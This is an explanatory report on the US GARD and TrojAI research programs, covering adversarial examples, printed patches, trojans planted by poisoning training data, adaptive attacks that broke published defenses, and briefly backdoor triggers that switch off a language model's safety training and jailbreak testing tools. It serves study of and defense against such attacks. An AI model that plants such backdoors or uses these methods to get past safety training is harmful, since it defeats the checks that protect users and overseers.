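# How US defense and intelligence research programs moved from attacks on image models to language models

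## What were GARD and TrojAI, and which attacks were they built to stop?

GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) and TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence) were research programs that the United States government started in 2019 to protect machine learning systems from attack. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Department of Defense, ran GARD. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), its counterpart in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, ran TrojAI. Both programs began with software that classifies images. GARD dealt with deceptive inputs, such as a doctored road sign in front of a car's camera, and TrojAI with hidden behavior that someone plants in the software before the user receives it.

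Both kinds of attack target a model, a program whose behavior comes mostly from training. An image classifier is trained on thousands of labeled pictures. The training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it (often millions), until its output mostly matches the labels. Nobody writes down what a stop sign looks like, so nobody can read the finished program to check what it will accept as one, and both kinds of attack depend on that.

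### How the two agencies fund research

DARPA and IARPA pay outside teams, mostly at universities and companies, to work on a problem for a fixed term. A program manager defines the problem and oversees the work. Matthew Marge, a program manager at DARPA, described the agency's purpose as "preventing technological surprise" in *Frontier AI for National Security* (2026).

GARD followed the usual course. Its first manager, Hava Siegelmann, held a meeting for prospective bidders on 6 February 2019. Six days later DARPA published the solicitation, the public document describing the problem, the schedule and the measures of success. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) sets out a 48-month plan in three phases, the first lasting 12 months and the others 18 months each, with a main evaluation toward the end of each phase. The agency reserved the right to pay in increments,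 with options for further work at the end of a phase, which lets a manager stop funding a team with disappointing results.

The funded teams, which the agencies call performers, compete for the awards. DARPA separated the teams that built GARD's defenses from those that tested them. An organization that won an award to build defenses could not also win the award to build the testbed, and a separate government evaluator was to devise the test scenarios.

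TrojAI was smaller and was meant to be more collaborative. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) invited proposals on behalf of that office and IARPA for two years of work, with the second year contingent on performance. The budget was to support eight to ten senior researchers at a fifth of their time, plus 16 to 20 graduate students and postdocs a year. The winners were to share code and hold weekly calls, and were not to compete with one another. In practice there was some competition, as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one of the program's test partners, hosted a public leaderboard. The program's own history, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls the resulting environment "competitive but transparent".

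TrojAI's test team ran the research teams' software on models those teams had never seen, a practice called sequestered evaluation. Without it, a team could tune its software to the test models and score well with a method that fails on others.

The last step is transition, in which the agency hands the results to an organization that will use or maintain them. DARPA wanted GARD's testbeds ready for transition by the third phase, and DefenseScoop (2024) reported that some of the program's tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office.

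Both solicitations also barred performers from inventing new attacks, so teams could defend only against attacks that researchers had already published.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a trained model gets it wrong. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which announced GARD, gave an example that was already standard. Researchers visually altered a stop sign in ways that would not confuse a human driver, but a model of the kind used in self-driving cars classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, which would lead a car acting on that label to accelerate through the junction.

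A simple example shows how small changes to an image can change a model's label. Take a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255, and a model that multiplies each brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the 10,000 results. A total above zero means "stop sign", and a total below zero means "speed limit". Suppose the original photograph scores +60. The attacker lowers the brightness of every pixel with a positive weight by one level and raises every pixel with a negative weight by one level. A person would not notice a change of one level in 256. But each pixel's change reduces the total by 0.01, so together the 10,000 changes reduce it by 100, to −40, and the model labels the image "speed limit" instead of "stop sign".

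Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 1. The attack works because every change pushes the total the same way. An attacker can therefore reliably produce inputs that ordinary noise almost never would, which is why DARPA put such noise outside GARD's scope. Real image classifiers are more complex than a simple sum, but many behave roughly like one over changes this small, and they usually take in far more than 10,000 numbers.

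An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a vision model miss or mislabel an object when placed in a scene. It makes large changes to a small part of the image. In the toy example, an attacker who can alter only a 10-by-10-pixel square, but can alter each pixel by 100 levels, also takes 100 off the total. People can see the patch, but it may look like a sticker or graffiti, and they have no reason to connect it with the model's mistake.

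In the solicitation, DARPA sorted the attacks partly by what the attacker knows. With "white box" access, the attacker has the model and its weights, as in the example above. With "black box" access, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. In a "blind" attack, the attacker can't query the model at all, and builds the deceptive input on another model in the hope that it will also fool the target. DARPA noted that researchers had rarely considered blind attacks. These attacks matter because keeping the model secret doesn't prevent them.

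Attacks also differed in whether they changed a digital image already inside the system or the physical scene in front of the sensor. Most research in 2019 concerned digital attacks. Physical attacks are more worrying for a military buyer, because an enemy who can put a sticker on a sign does not need to break into the system. DARPA asked for at least one physical test in each phase, and for work on audio or video as well as still images.

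### Trojans

A trojan, which much of the literature calls a backdoor, is behavior that someone deliberately hides in a model and that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the input. The trigger can be a pattern, word or condition. IARPA's *TrojAI* program page gives the example of a model that sorts people into possible soldiers and civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An attacker could train that model to label anyone with a certain military patch (a cloth badge, not an adversarial patch) as a civilian. The model would do well on its acceptance tests because the test pictures would not include the patch, but it would later label a soldier wearing one as a civilian.

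The example shows that a good trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the trojan will activate during testing and be discovered. A badge that half an army already wears, for instance, would be too common. The attacker should also be able to produce the trigger at will.

An attacker may need to alter very little training data to plant a trojan. The U.S. Army Research Office described an attacker who adds a few pictures to the training data of a road-sign classifier, showing stop signs with yellow squares on them labeled as speed limit signs. The model learns this false rule along with the correct ones, so a yellow sticky note on a stop sign is then enough to make a car run it. Reese and colleagues cite demonstrations in which attackers needed to poison only 0.005 percent of the training data, or five in every 100,000 examples. An attacker with access to the finished model can edit its weights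 directly instead of poisoning the data.

Both programs aimed to prevent nearly the same accident, a car driving past a stop sign, but they assumed different attacks. GARD's attacker has to find an alteration to the sign that fools an intact model, whereas TrojAI's has already corrupted the model to respond to a chosen alteration, such as a sticky note. The note would do nothing to a clean model, and the defender learns nothing by inspecting the note. The defender's best chance is to examine the model before anyone deploys it, and TrojAI set out to automate that examination.

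The two programs overlapped. GARD's solicitation encouraged performers to defend against trojans planted through poisoned data, and it scheduled trojan tests for the second phase. TrojAI also had to deal with adversarial examples, because software that searches for a pattern that can flip a model's output may well find one in a clean model and falsely report a trojan. The Army Research Office expected such false alarms. It planned to reduce them by training the test models with the latest published defenses against adversarial examples, and by using triggers that were fairly large and worked under varied lighting and viewing angles. It acknowledged that adversarial examples can have those properties too, but counted on such examples being rarer.

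Researchers do not yet know whether a planted flaw differs in any detectable way from an accidental one, and the Army Research Office said only that reliably telling the two apart "may be" possible.

### Why both programs began in 2019

By 2019 researchers had been publishing adversarial examples for about five years, and defenses kept failing. DARPA described an arms race in its solicitation, with each new defense prompting an attack that got around it. It wrote that "the field now appears increasingly pessimistic" about whether defending would ever be as easy as attacking, and that recent theory suggested such attacks might be inevitable for the deep neural networks in common use.

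The most promising defense at the time was adversarial training, which means training a model on altered inputs so that it learns to label them correctly. DARPA said the method withstood any attack that keeps its changes within a set size. But it was slow, and it protected only against the kind of change that the developer had measured and planned for. For example, a model trained to withstand one-level changes to every pixel is not especially protected against a sticker. DARPA wanted defenses that would cover whole classes of attack, and a theory to explain why models are vulnerable.

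Siegelmann also thought that machine learning had been deployed too hastily. "We've rushed ahead, paying little attention to vulnerabilities inherent in ML platforms," she said in DARPA's announcement.

IARPA was more concerned with supply chains. Nextgov's *IARPA Is Trying Keep Adversaries From Corrupting AI Tools* (2018) reported on a draft solicitation in which officials argued that modern models learn from crowdsourced data sets too vast to clean or monitor. The final version gave the example of a billion data points. Many developers also adapt a published model to a new task instead of training one from scratch, a practice called transfer learning, and a trojan can survive the adaptation. Others buy a finished model from a vendor and never see the training data. IARPA therefore assumed the worst case, in which the user has the complete model but no reliable history of it, and asked for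 software that could scan roughly 1,000 models a day without human help.

DARPA began GARD after years of broken defenses had shown that the problem was hard. Research on trojans, the focus of IARPA's TrojAI, was "in its infancy", in the words of Reese and colleagues, which may be why IARPA planned for only two years at first.

### Language models, and the programs to 2026

A language model is trained to predict and produce text; here the term always means a large one, of the kind behind chatbots. Developers usually give such a model safety training so that it refuses requests such as help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. Like an adversarial example, a jailbreak requires no tampering with the model beforehand, but text comes in discrete units, so an attacker cannot change a word slightly, as they could change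 a pixel value by one level in 256. Language models can also have trojans. Reese and colleagues describe triggers that switch off a model's safety training and others that make it write insecure code.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, giving the general public access to a language model whose failures had little in common with those of image models that misread road signs. In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA and gave outside researchers the weights of a capable language model, which TrojAI needed before it could start work on language models.

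In order of their start, the programs that matter to the story are these:

- 2019 to 2024: GARD, which DARPA opened to proposals in February 2019 and which, according to budget documents that DefenseScoop quoted, was to wind down in fiscal 2024.
- 2019 to 2026: TrojAI, which IARPA opened to proposals in May 2019 and extended in 2022, and whose final report carries the date 23 January 2026.
- 2023 to 2025: the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in automated software repair. GovCon Wire's *Diving Into 3 Key DARPA AI Programs* dates its announcement to August 2023, and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) appeared at its close two years later.
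- From 2023: IARPA's *BENGAL*, on the vulnerabilities of language models, with a solicitation in November 2023 and two years of research beginning in 2026.
- From May 2024: Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), in which DARPA (2024) seeks mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can and cannot do.
- From January 2025: SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), whose first public notice was DARPA's *Future Program* (2025).
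- From June 2026: DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a joint program with the National Science Foundation.

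## What did GARD build, and what did it learn about defending image models?

DARPA gave GARD three aims in its 2019 solicitation: a theory of why attackers can deceive models, defenses that hold against broad classes of attack, and a way to test defenses in realistic scenarios. The program made the most progress on testing.

### Teams and targets

Bidders could propose work on the theory, the defenses or both, and DARPA planned a single award for the test framework. DARPA called the defenses "the heart of the GARD program". The tests were to become harder over time. The first phase would use a single camera or microphone, and the third would use combinations such as video with sound and give the attacker full access to the model.

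Intel announced in April 2020 that it would lead one of the GARD teams with Georgia Tech under a four-year award. They planned to improve object detection by checking whether a model's output is coherent in space, time and meaning. For example, the check would flag a stop sign that the model labels as a speed limit sign for a single frame of video. Biometric Update's *Intel takes the lead on DARPA effort to end machine learning spoofing*, citing a report in Protocol, put the number of other organizations at 15, including IBM, SRI International and Johns Hopkins University.

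Siegelmann left DARPA unexpectedly just before the work began, and Bruce Draper, a computer vision researcher from Colorado State University, took over. In *How to secure AI systems*, a 2023 podcast interview by the Open Source Initiative, Draper said universities had developed most of the defenses and companies had developed most of the testing tools.

Accuracy under attack is a poor measure of a defense by itself, because some attacks do little damage in the first place. DARPA therefore compared four accuracies:

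- N, the model's accuracy with no attack and no defense
- P, its accuracy under attack with no defense
- B, its accuracy under attack with an existing defense, such as adversarial training
- M, its accuracy under attack with the new defense

The Defense Figure of Merit, (M − P) / (N − P), is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense recovers. The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense, (M − P) / (B − P), divides the accuracy the new defense recovers by the accuracy the existing defense recovers. Suppose an attack cuts a model's accuracy from 90 percent (N) to 10 (P), adversarial training brings it back to 30 (B), and a new defense brings it back to 70 (M). The new defense recovers 60 of the 80 lost points, a figure of merit of 0.75, and three times the 20 points that adversarial training recovers.

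For images, DARPA wanted a figure of merit above 0.3 in the first phase, 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third, while beating the existing defense, adversarial training, by factors of 1.3, 2 and 3. For sound and video, the third-phase factor was 100. A defense can hardly recover more accuracy than the attack took away, so a hundredfold improvement was possible only if the existing defense recovered 1 percent of the loss or less. Either DARPA expected adversarial training to be almost useless on sound and video, or it had not checked what the figure implied.

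### Testing a defense in Armory

The program's testers compared defenses in Armory, a software testbed that the contractor Two Six Technologies looked after. Armory's *Scenarios* and its companion pages describe how a test runs:

1. The tester picks a scenario, which fixes the model's task and what the attacker can do. In one Armory scenario from 2020, the model classifies overhead images in real time, and a human operator may be monitoring it.
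2. In a configuration file, the tester names the dataset, the model, the attack and the defense.
3. Armory runs the model on the original images and records its accuracy.
4. It runs the attack, which alters each image so as to mislead the model, and feeds the altered images to the defended model.
5. It records the accuracy on the altered images and the size of the alterations. As Armory's *Measurement Overview* explains, it can also record how often the model gave the label that the attacker wanted.

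To calculate DARPA's two ratios, the tester repeats the run twice, once with no defense and once with adversarial training. The size of the alterations matters because an attacker who is allowed to replace the whole image can fool any model and most people.

Armory runs each test in a container, a package that holds the necessary software, datasets and baseline models. Without one, other laboratories often can't repeat a test. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 211 papers with publicly posted code for a defense, but could reproduce only 46. Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions.

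Many of Armory's attacks came from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source library that IBM had started before GARD. Draper said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* that GARD "made it better". ART covers adversarial examples and poisoned training data, as well as two kinds of attack that DARPA had put outside GARD's scope: copying a model by querying it and recovering information about its training data. Draper meant ART for a model's developers and Armory for the people who check the model afterwards, who may work for a buyer. He also hoped that developers would share ART's interfaces, so that everyone could quickly install a new defense once somebody found it.

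DARPA (2021) released these tools to the public in December 2021, and evaluations continued. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed* lists a version of Armory for an eighth evaluation, which fits DARPA's plan to hold two evaluations a year for four years.

The release also included a self-study course from Google Research with a set of "test dummies". Each dummy is a simple version of a common defense idea, with a known flaw. The student has to find the flaw and write an attack that exploits it. Draper thought researchers needed the practice. According to DARPA's announcement, they often believed a defense would work against a wide range of attacks, then found that it failed when the attack changed slightly.

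### Attackers who know the defense

A defense can pass a test just because the tester used the wrong attack. The remedy is an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one that the attacker builds after the defense is complete, using full knowledge of how the defense works.

Adaptive attacks are designed to break a particular defense. Almost nobody tested new defenses with them in 2017, but nearly everybody did by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen defenses they examined from the leading machine learning conferences. Almost all the designers had tried adaptive attacks, but they had commonly reused an attack built for a different defense without rethinking it for theirs.

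One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, was meant to stop attackers from using the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how much a small change in brightness would change the model's score for the correct label. In the earlier example of a model that adds up weighted brightnesses, the gradient is the list of weights. An attacker with access to the model usually calculates the gradient, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats. The defense made each layer of the network keep only its k largest values and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can then alter which values are kept, so the score changes abruptly, and a gradient calculated for one image is useless for an almost identical one.

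The designers combined this with adversarial training and reported 50.0 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255. Tramèr and colleagues first ran the usual attack for 400 steps instead of the designers' 40, but it seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random variations of the image, which smoothed out the jumps. After 100 steps of this, the model's accuracy was 0.16 percent, compared with about 10 percent for random guessing. The defense had made the model weaker than it would have been with adversarial training alone.

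Another of the thirteen, The Odds Are Odd, was a detector that added random noise to each image and flagged the image if the model's scores shifted too much, as they tend to do with adversarial examples. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4 percent of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered images until the model's scores matched those of an ordinary photograph of something else, and the detector's simpler version caught 17 percent. When they also accounted for the added noise, it caught none.

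Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each one has to fit the defense it targets. If so, a testbed that runs ready-made attacks can show that a defense is weak but not that it is strong, since a good score in Armory might only mean that nobody had yet written the right attack. DARPA's rule against inventing attacks was probably a smaller limitation, because Tramèr and colleagues had broken all thirteen defenses they tested with techniques already in the literature.

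Carlini and colleagues later tried to automate breaking defenses with language models. Their agent, a language model that could write and run its own code, broke 75 percent of 24 defenses from Google's self-study course but only 13 percent of the defenses in ordinary research code. A different model broke 54 percent of the course defenses and 21 percent of those in research code. Results on the course evidently overstate how well language models will do on real defenses. These results date from March 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since.

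### Photographed patches

A sticker put on a road sign to fool an image model has to work from many distances and angles, and in any weather. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, tested how well printed patches work in these conditions. DARPA counts the resulting dataset, APRICOT, among GARD's products, although the photographs were taken in the summer of 2019, before the program's planned start that December.

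In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) attacked three object detectors, models that draw a labeled box around each object in a picture. They designed 60 patches, a round one and a square one for each detector and each of ten kinds of object. Each patch was meant to make a detector report an object that was not there, such as an apple or a person. The researchers optimized the patches over random backgrounds, sizes and rotations so that they would work from different viewpoints. They then printed the patches 10 inches across and gave them to 20 volunteers, who used their phones to take 1,011 photographs of them in public places. The patch typically fills about 2 percent of the picture.

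The researchers also pasted the patches digitally into other photographs for comparison. The table gives the share of pictures in which a patch fooled the detector it was designed for.

| Detector | Intended object, pasted in | Intended object, photographed | Any false object, pasted in | Any false object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
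| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Against detectors that they were not designed for, the photographed patches produced the intended object between 0 and 14 percent of the time.

The printed patches did much worse than the digital ones, partly because the digital patches were generally larger, filling 5 to 25 percent of the picture. Among patches that filled less than a tenth of the picture, those for Faster R-CNN made it detect the intended object in 7 percent of the digital pictures and 15 percent of the photographs. The rate for detecting any false object was still about half as high in the photographs, at 41 percent compared with 80 percent. In the 11 photographs where a patch filled more than a tenth of the picture, Faster R-CNN detected the intended object every time. This is a small sample, but it suggests that an attacker who can put a patch close to the camera is much more likely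 to succeed than the table indicates.

The rates for "any false object" may also make the patches look more dangerous than they are. The detectors often labeled round patches as doughnuts or frisbees and square ones as kites, and a brightly colored disc that had not been optimized might well cause the same mistake.

Braunegg and colleagues also trained a model to find the patches. Its average precision was 0.94 out of 1 under a lenient scoring rule. But a model they trained on patches of random noise scored the same, so both had probably learned to notice bright, busy shapes rather than anything specific to an attack. The researchers expected that an attacker who knew about the detector could get past it, for example with a patch in more natural colors.

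### What the defenses achieved

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021), a GARD-funded paper from Johns Hopkins University and the University of Maryland, described a defense that removes patches from a picture before the object detector processes it. The software first marks every pixel that seems to belong to a patch. An attacker who knows this will design a patch that confuses the marking, so the researchers trained the software on patches of that kind. The software then assumes that the patch is a square of one of several sizes, and blacks out every such square that roughly matches the marked pixels. If the marking is wrong by no more than a set number of pixels, the blacked-out area is certain to cover the whole patch.

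They tested it on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with patches of 100 by 100 pixels. The scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds the objects with few false alarms.

| Defense | No attack | Attacker ignores the defense | Attacker adapts to the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
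| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| Segment and Complete | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

JPEG compression blurs a patch's fine detail, but it stops working well once the attacker accounts for it. Segment and Complete loses only one point when the attacker adapts, mostly because it was trained on patches designed to confuse its marking step. Without that training and the squares, it scored 18.7 under adaptive attack, hardly better than JPEG compression.

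DARPA's formulas work for these scores as well as for accuracy. Segment and Complete recovered 29.6 of the 34.6 points that the attack had removed, a figure of merit of 0.86, and did about seven times as well as adversarial training. Over other patch sizes, and on a set of overhead images, the figure of merit ranges from 0.75 to 0.85. That is above DARPA's second-phase target but below its third-phase target of 0.95. But Liu and colleagues were testing their own defense, against the strongest adaptive attack they could find. Most designers of the thirteen broken defenses had also run their own adaptive tests.

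In a test on 138 photographs from APRICOT, the defense cut the number of patches that produced the intended object from 11 (7.97 percent) to 3 (2.17 percent). Liu and colleagues had trained the software on the other APRICOT photographs, which show different patches made by the same method. An attacker with a new method might do better, and the defense was also less effective against fainter patches.

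Other GARD teams wanted proofs that would hold even against attacks nobody has invented yet. Several worked on randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to each of many copies of an image and takes the label the model gives most often. A small change to the original image can only slightly change how often the model gives each label. So if one label leads by enough, no change below a certain size can alter the result, whatever the attacker knows.

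The size of a change is measured as a distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with each change expressed as a fraction of the full brightness range. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 on that scale and 99 percent of the copies get the label "stop sign", the guarantee extends to a distance of 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. (In a normal distribution, 99 percent of values lie below 2.33 standard deviations above the mean.) In an image of 100 by 100 pixels, changing every pixel by one level out of 255 gives a distance of 0.39, which is within the guarantee. Changing a 10-by-10-pixel square by 100 levels gives 3.9, which is far outside it. Both changes did the same damage to the simple model described earlier, so a guarantee against the faint attack may not cover the sticker.

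The GARD-funded papers extended the method. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) covers guarantees about the model's confidence as well as the label it gives. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) describes a defense that adds noise to the model's internal representation of the image instead of the image itself. *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* (2023) is about the common practice of also adding noise during training.

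### How far GARD met its aims

By Draper's own account, the theory fell short. "Right now, the practice is ahead of the theory," he said in the 2023 interview, and there was "still a long way to go". Nobody could say how much security a defense gave an image model. Draper wanted a theory that would let engineers do so, much as the theory behind encryption lets them say how much security a longer key adds.

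DARPA had asked for defenses against broad classes of attack, and Segment and Complete is a fair example. It handles patches of several shapes and sizes, including some made with methods not used in its training. But it does nothing against a faint change spread over the whole image, while the guarantees from randomized smoothing cover faint changes but not patches. Draper no longer expected a general solution for AI. "That sort of silver bullet has never happened in cyber defense," he said. He hoped instead for a community that would keep producing new defenses as new attacks appeared, which is close to the arms race DARPA had complained of in 2019, though with better tools for the defenders.

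The testing tools came closest to what DARPA had asked for. They were public halfway through the program and made it much easier to repeat someone else's test. But adaptive attacks require ingenuity that the tools could not provide, so a defense's good result still depended on who had tried to break it and how hard they had tried.

Image models remained vulnerable after GARD wound down in fiscal 2024, and DARPA then studied attacks on military AI under SABER. Carlini and colleagues counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later research showed to be ineffective. Adversarial training still helps, but it doesn't stop every attack. In *ARMOR++* (2026), an automated attack on an adversarially trained model for detecting faked images succeeded 19.8 percent of the time, compared with 6.1 percent for the strongest conventional attack tested.

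## How did GARD end, and what became of its tools and researchers?

GARD ended on schedule in fiscal 2024, and some of its tools went to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, described the transfer at a Center for Strategic and International Studies event in March 2024. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reported his remarks and cited Pentagon budget documents. According to those documents, DARPA planned to hand over GARD's results during fiscal 2024 and requested no money for fiscal 2025 because the program was ending.

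### Scheduled end or cancellation?

DARPA probably did not drop GARD in favor of language models, although the program closed less than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 48 months of work that DARPA planned from December 2019 would have ended in December 2023, and Intel's four-year award would have run until about April 2024. Both dates fall in fiscal 2024, which ran from 1 October 2023 to 30 September 2024. DARPA had therefore set the program's approximate end date more than three years before ChatGPT existed.

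The releases of Armory, GARD's testing software, are also consistent with the program running its full term. They go up to the eighth evaluation, the last that DARPA had planned. If DARPA had cut GARD short, the last evaluations would probably be missing.

Two Six Technologies was expecting GARD's end well before Turek spoke. In its 2023 *Armory open-source strategy*, the company promised to support GARD's version of Armory "through the duration of the GARD research program into 2024". In later documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*, it wrote that the program "has reached its conclusion".

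DARPA could have extended GARD, as IARPA extended TrojAI in 2022. Neither Turek nor the budget documents, as DefenseScoop reported them, gave a reason why it didn't, and growing interest in language models may have played a part. But DARPA usually leaves later development to others. Turek said the agency works "very early in the research pipeline", so letting a four-year program end on schedule needs no special explanation.

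### What CDAO did with the tools

The Pentagon formed CDAO in 2022 to speed up AI adoption across the Department of Defense. Turek called it a logical recipient for GARD's results because it can share tools with the whole department, so DARPA would not have to find a user in each service.

CDAO put the tools into its shared test software, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), slides from the month before Turek's remarks, lists eleven JATIC tools, including Armory and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), the library that supplied many of Armory's attacks. Most of the others have little to do with attackers. For example, one checks a dataset for wrong labels, and another distorts images in the ways a real camera might.

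CDAO created JATIC because many of the department's testers knew little about AI and found research software hard to use. JATIC started with image classification and object detection, which were also GARD's main subjects. Language models do not appear among the tools. CDAO mentioned generative AI only in a list of lessons from its testing work, noting that such systems make it more important to evaluate the person and the AI together.

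The transfer had begun in 2023, while DARPA was still funding GARD. In *Armory-library*, Two Six Technologies credits both a DARPA contract and a US Army contract for JATIC. In its notes to *heart-library*, IBM credits CDAO for a third contract. The Army and CDAO contract numbers are almost identical, with the final digits 2035 and 2037, and both include the code for fiscal 2023, so the government probably awarded them in one batch. In effect, CDAO was paying two GARD contractors to adapt their tools for military testers.

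IBM's product under that contract is HEART, the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. According to IBM Research's *Introduction to HEART*, it contains a selection of ART's methods for Defense Department testers. IBM chose the methods to cover three distinctions:

- whether an attacker could carry out the attack on a physical object
- what kind of change the attack makes to the input
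- whether the attacker needs access to the model's weights

HEART follows the common JATIC rules for passing models, data and scores between programs, so testers can use it with the other tools. It also has a graphical version for people who write little code.

CDAO seems to have received more of GARD's tests than of its defenses. Turek said that GARD had "built state-of-the-art defenses" and that CDAO had some of the resulting tools. But HEART's three main modules cover attacks, models and metrics, not defenses. The new version of Armory can test a defense, but the example in its documentation is JPEG compression, which Liu and colleagues had found does little against an attacker who accounts for it. Testers could get other defenses, including randomized smoothing, from ART. CDAO's slides don't show that anyone has installed a GARD defense in a military system.

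CDAO wanted its guidance to get testers without AI expertise to "an ~80-90% solution". That may be realistic for checking a dataset's labels, but adapting an attack to a particular defense takes expertise that HEART's ready-made attacks can't replace.

### Armory after GARD

Two Six Technologies began the JATIC version of Armory as an exact copy of GARD's. The company expected it to change radically, and by its own account it did. The company first kept the new code on a closed server because CDAO had not decided how JATIC should handle open-source software. It then proposed making the new version public and letting it replace the old one. The public copy would be authoritative, and JATIC's server would check it for changes once a minute. The company would keep its internal planning notes private on the JATIC server.

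The new version, Armory-library, is a set of Python functions that testers call from their own programs. GARD's version ran each test inside a container from a configuration file, which suited a program that needed to repeat the same evaluation for many teams. The company's worked example uses a standard gradient method to attack a classifier of food photographs.

Armory-library covers fewer kinds of attack than its predecessor, GARD's version. It specializes in adversarial examples, and its developers left poisoning for a future release. GARD's version could also test models trained on poisoned data, and the last release that Ecosyste.ms lists for it fixes a bug in those tests.

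| Software | Who maintains it | Latest known release |
|---|---|---|
| Armory, GARD version | Two Six Technologies, until it retired the software in 2024 | 0.19.2 |
| Armory-library | Two Six Technologies | 24.6.1, 26 June 2024 |
| ART | A Linux Foundation project, with IBM leading development | 1.20.1, 7 July 2025 |
| HEART | IBM Research | 0.5.0 |

Two Six Technologies had promised JATIC a new version of Armory every quarter. By the end of August 2025, the latest version was fourteen months old, according to Ecosyste.ms. Work on the code had continued, with 73 changes in the year to July 2025, but few people were using the public copy, which had 61 downloads in a month. The version that the company had told outsiders to stop using had 227 downloads in an earlier count, according to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*. These figures exclude downloads from JATIC's own server, so military use could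 be higher.

### The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox after GARD

ART has done much better. DARPA had helped to mature it but had never been its only backer, so it was less vulnerable when GARD ended. IBM gave the project to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software, and IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* states that IBM's team still leads development. In June 2026, pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* counted about 27,700 downloads in the previous 30 days and 1.9 million in total. Some of these came from automated systems that reinstall the software for every test.

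The developers of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) have kept it up to date for image models. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* describes a 2025 release that added support for recent versions of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, and dropped support for two obsolete machine learning frameworks. No newer release had come out by June 2026, though the code last changed in December 2025, according to OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*.

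Neither the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) nor Armory has become a tool for testing language models. ART's documentation has more than 50 entries for attacks that alter a model's input, including printed patches and attacks on speech recognition and malware detectors, but none for jailbreaks. Armory-library can load models from Hugging Face's Transformers, a collection that includes many language models, but its documented tasks are image classification and object detection.

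Adding language models to the software would require a new way to score results as well as new attacks. The software measures an image classifier's accuracy by comparing its labels with the correct ones. A jailbreak has no correct label, so someone has to judge whether the model's answer is harmful. IBM Research built a separate program for this, ARES, which PyPI's *AI Robustness Evaluation System* describes. ARES sends a language model harmful requests disguised in various ways, then judges the replies either by searching for common refusal phrases, which is quick but crude, or by using another language model. One of its attacks uses the gradient, as attacks on image models do, to find text that makes a request more likely to succeed. The project's page credits IBM Research and mentions neither DARPA nor CDAO.

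### The missing final report

DARPA does not appear to have published a final report on GARD. In December 2025, DARPA's program page, *GARD*, still described the research in the present tense and invited researchers to "check back often for updates". The page lists Armory, ART, the APRICOT photographs and Google's self-study course, but it gives no evaluation results and doesn't mention that the program has ended.

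TrojAI left a much fuller record than GARD, including a final report and NIST's public leaderboard. Outsiders can run the same kinds of test that GARD used but can't look up how its teams scored, so it is unclear whether any defense reached DARPA's third-phase target of recovering 95 percent of the accuracy lost to an attack. The best public evidence is in the teams' own papers, and researchers are more likely to publish a defense that worked than one that failed. Contractors normally write final technical reports for DARPA, so a fuller account may exist inside the government.

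### Where the researchers went

Two Six Technologies and IBM continued with the same tools for a new customer, though not always with the same people. Three engineers made all the changes to Two Six's Armory-library in the year to July 2025, and none of them is listed as a contributor to GARD's version. The people who built the original testbed had apparently moved to other work.

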